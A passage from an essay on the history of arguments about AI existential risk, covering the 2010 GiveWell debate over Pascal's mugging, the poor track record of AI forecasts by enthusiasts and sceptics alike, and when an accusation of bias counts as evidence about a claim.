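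The discussion on GiveWell's blog in August 2010 involved less extreme numbers. Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student, compared work to prevent extinction with voting. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, but nobody calls asking for that vote a mugging. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only the seven billion or so people then alive. An effort with a one in ten million chance of achieving this lowers the risk by one in a billion and saves seven expected lives. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do that much.

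Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not in themselves bother him. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He used "mugging" to mean a story with no serious evidence behind it, whose probability he could not estimate beyond saying that it seemed very low. Beckstead replied that people can often be sure that a probability is above some minimum without knowing what it is. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he put the chance at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky could not find even a minimum for SIAI's chance of success. He was also troubled that the arguments for working on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people involved.

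Another reader, Ian Turner, raised what may be the most practical objection, that the charity might cause the disaster it hoped to prevent. By Beckstead's figures, a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction is worth seven lives. If the same work also has a 0.9 in a billion chance of causing extinction, it is worth only 0.7 lives, and if the chance of causing extinction is slightly larger than the chance of preventing it, the donation kills people on average. Nobody can measure which of two such small probabilities is larger.

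Pascal's mugging is a good reply to a donor who relies on an infinitesimal chance. It does not apply to most people who fear AI, because they do not think the danger is tiny. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put it at 5%, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks. A sceptic has to show that such estimates are far too high, which is a dispute about AI and not about how to handle large numbers. Karnofsky came to treat the danger as a priority, and by 2016 he was helping to direct large grants for work on it, some of which went to the institute he had criticised.

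### The record of forecasts

Some forecasts by those who feared AI clearly show wishful or fearful thinking. Yudkowsky admitted in his chapter that he had once given a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2006 this seemed to him "complete gibberish", and he could no longer say where he had got the numbers. By 2025 machines could discuss almost any subject, which some people would count as a success for the forecast, but the superintelligence he had been hoping for had not arrived.

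Yudkowsky learned to distrust narrow estimates of when advanced AI would arrive, yet by 2025 he was nearly certain that superintelligent AI, if built, would cause human extinction. In their book, he and Soares defend this certainty by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. But people can predict this because they have seen ice melt many times, and no one has seen what happens after a superintelligent AI is built.

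The Extropians' predictions were no more accurate than his date. In 1995 seven of them, including Drexler and the cryptographer Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by 2026. These forecasts were about ageing and nanotechnology rather than AI, but they suggest that the circle expected technology to advance much faster than it did.

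Forecasts of AI have generally been poor, whoever made them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so experts agreed with one another no better than non-experts did. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

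The technology writer Kevin Kelly had suggested that people predict a technological escape from death just in time to save themselves, and Hughes repeated the idea in his chapter. Armstrong and colleagues used this collection to test for that bias. They compared forecasters' predicted dates with their expected lifespans and found no evidence of it. They attributed much of the experts' poor record to the lack of quick feedback.

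Case studies of early AI predictions show why a forecast should not be judged by who made it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in two months at Dartmouth College. They knew more about computers than almost anyone and had a record of solving hard problems, but they were badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy and correctly predicted that the optimism would fade.

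But Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, and language models now do so routinely. Armstrong and colleagues still listed the Dartmouth tasks as unfinished in 2014. Other sceptical forecasts also underestimated progress. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took nineteen. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well the best program would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would earn an A on five out of six of his economics exams before 2029, and two months later GPT-4 earned an A on the exam that an earlier model had nearly failed.

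Researchers have sometimes argued from their own difficulties. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, wrote that he was not remotely worried because he had been toiling for months on an AI algorithm. His toil was good evidence that his algorithm was hard to write, but weaker evidence about methods other people would try. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi, one of the best physicists alive, answered "Nuts!" to the suggestion that a chain reaction might make a nuclear weapon possible.

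Even people who feared AI have underestimated it. Around the end of 2021, Christiano gave about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. Unlike the collection of 95 predictions, these sceptical misses are selected examples, so they cannot show that doubters err more often than enthusiasts. They do show that doubt is not a safe way to avoid bias.

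### When is a charge of bias evidence?

A town has a fire on 1% of nights. Its night watchman shouts "Fire!" on 90% of nights with a fire and 5% of nights without one, so the chance of a fire after a shout is about 15%. If the townspeople then learn that he is so nervous that he shouts on 60% of nights without a fire, the chance falls to about 1.5%. His nervousness matters because the town was relying on his word, but it only brings the estimate back almost to the original 1%, not below it. If he is holding a burning curtain, his nervousness makes no difference, because the town no longer has to rely on his word.

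A charge of bias is therefore evidence about whether a claim is true when two conditions hold. People must be relying on someone's judgment because they cannot check the reasons for it, and the bias must make that person likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Yudkowsky's 90% forecast met both conditions, since only his judgment supported it and overconfident people give narrow ranges of dates whatever the facts are. His argument against Hibbard was that a machine cannot work out from fifteen labelled examples which of two rules its trainers meant. That argument met neither condition, because anyone can check it and his biases do not affect whether it is valid.

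Anyone who accuses others of bias should also be willing to say what evidence would count against the accusation. Kelly's idea about forecasters and death could be tested, and the data went against it. Carrico's theory treated his critics' objections as symptoms, so no reply could have counted against it.

Bias can do harm even when every argument is open to inspection, because people choose which arguments to present. A group that wants to be afraid may publish ten sound reasons for fear and never look for reasons against it. Readers who suspect this can search for what the group left out. In SIAI's case, they could start with the objections raised by Hanson, Hibbard and Goertzel and check which ones the institute had answered.
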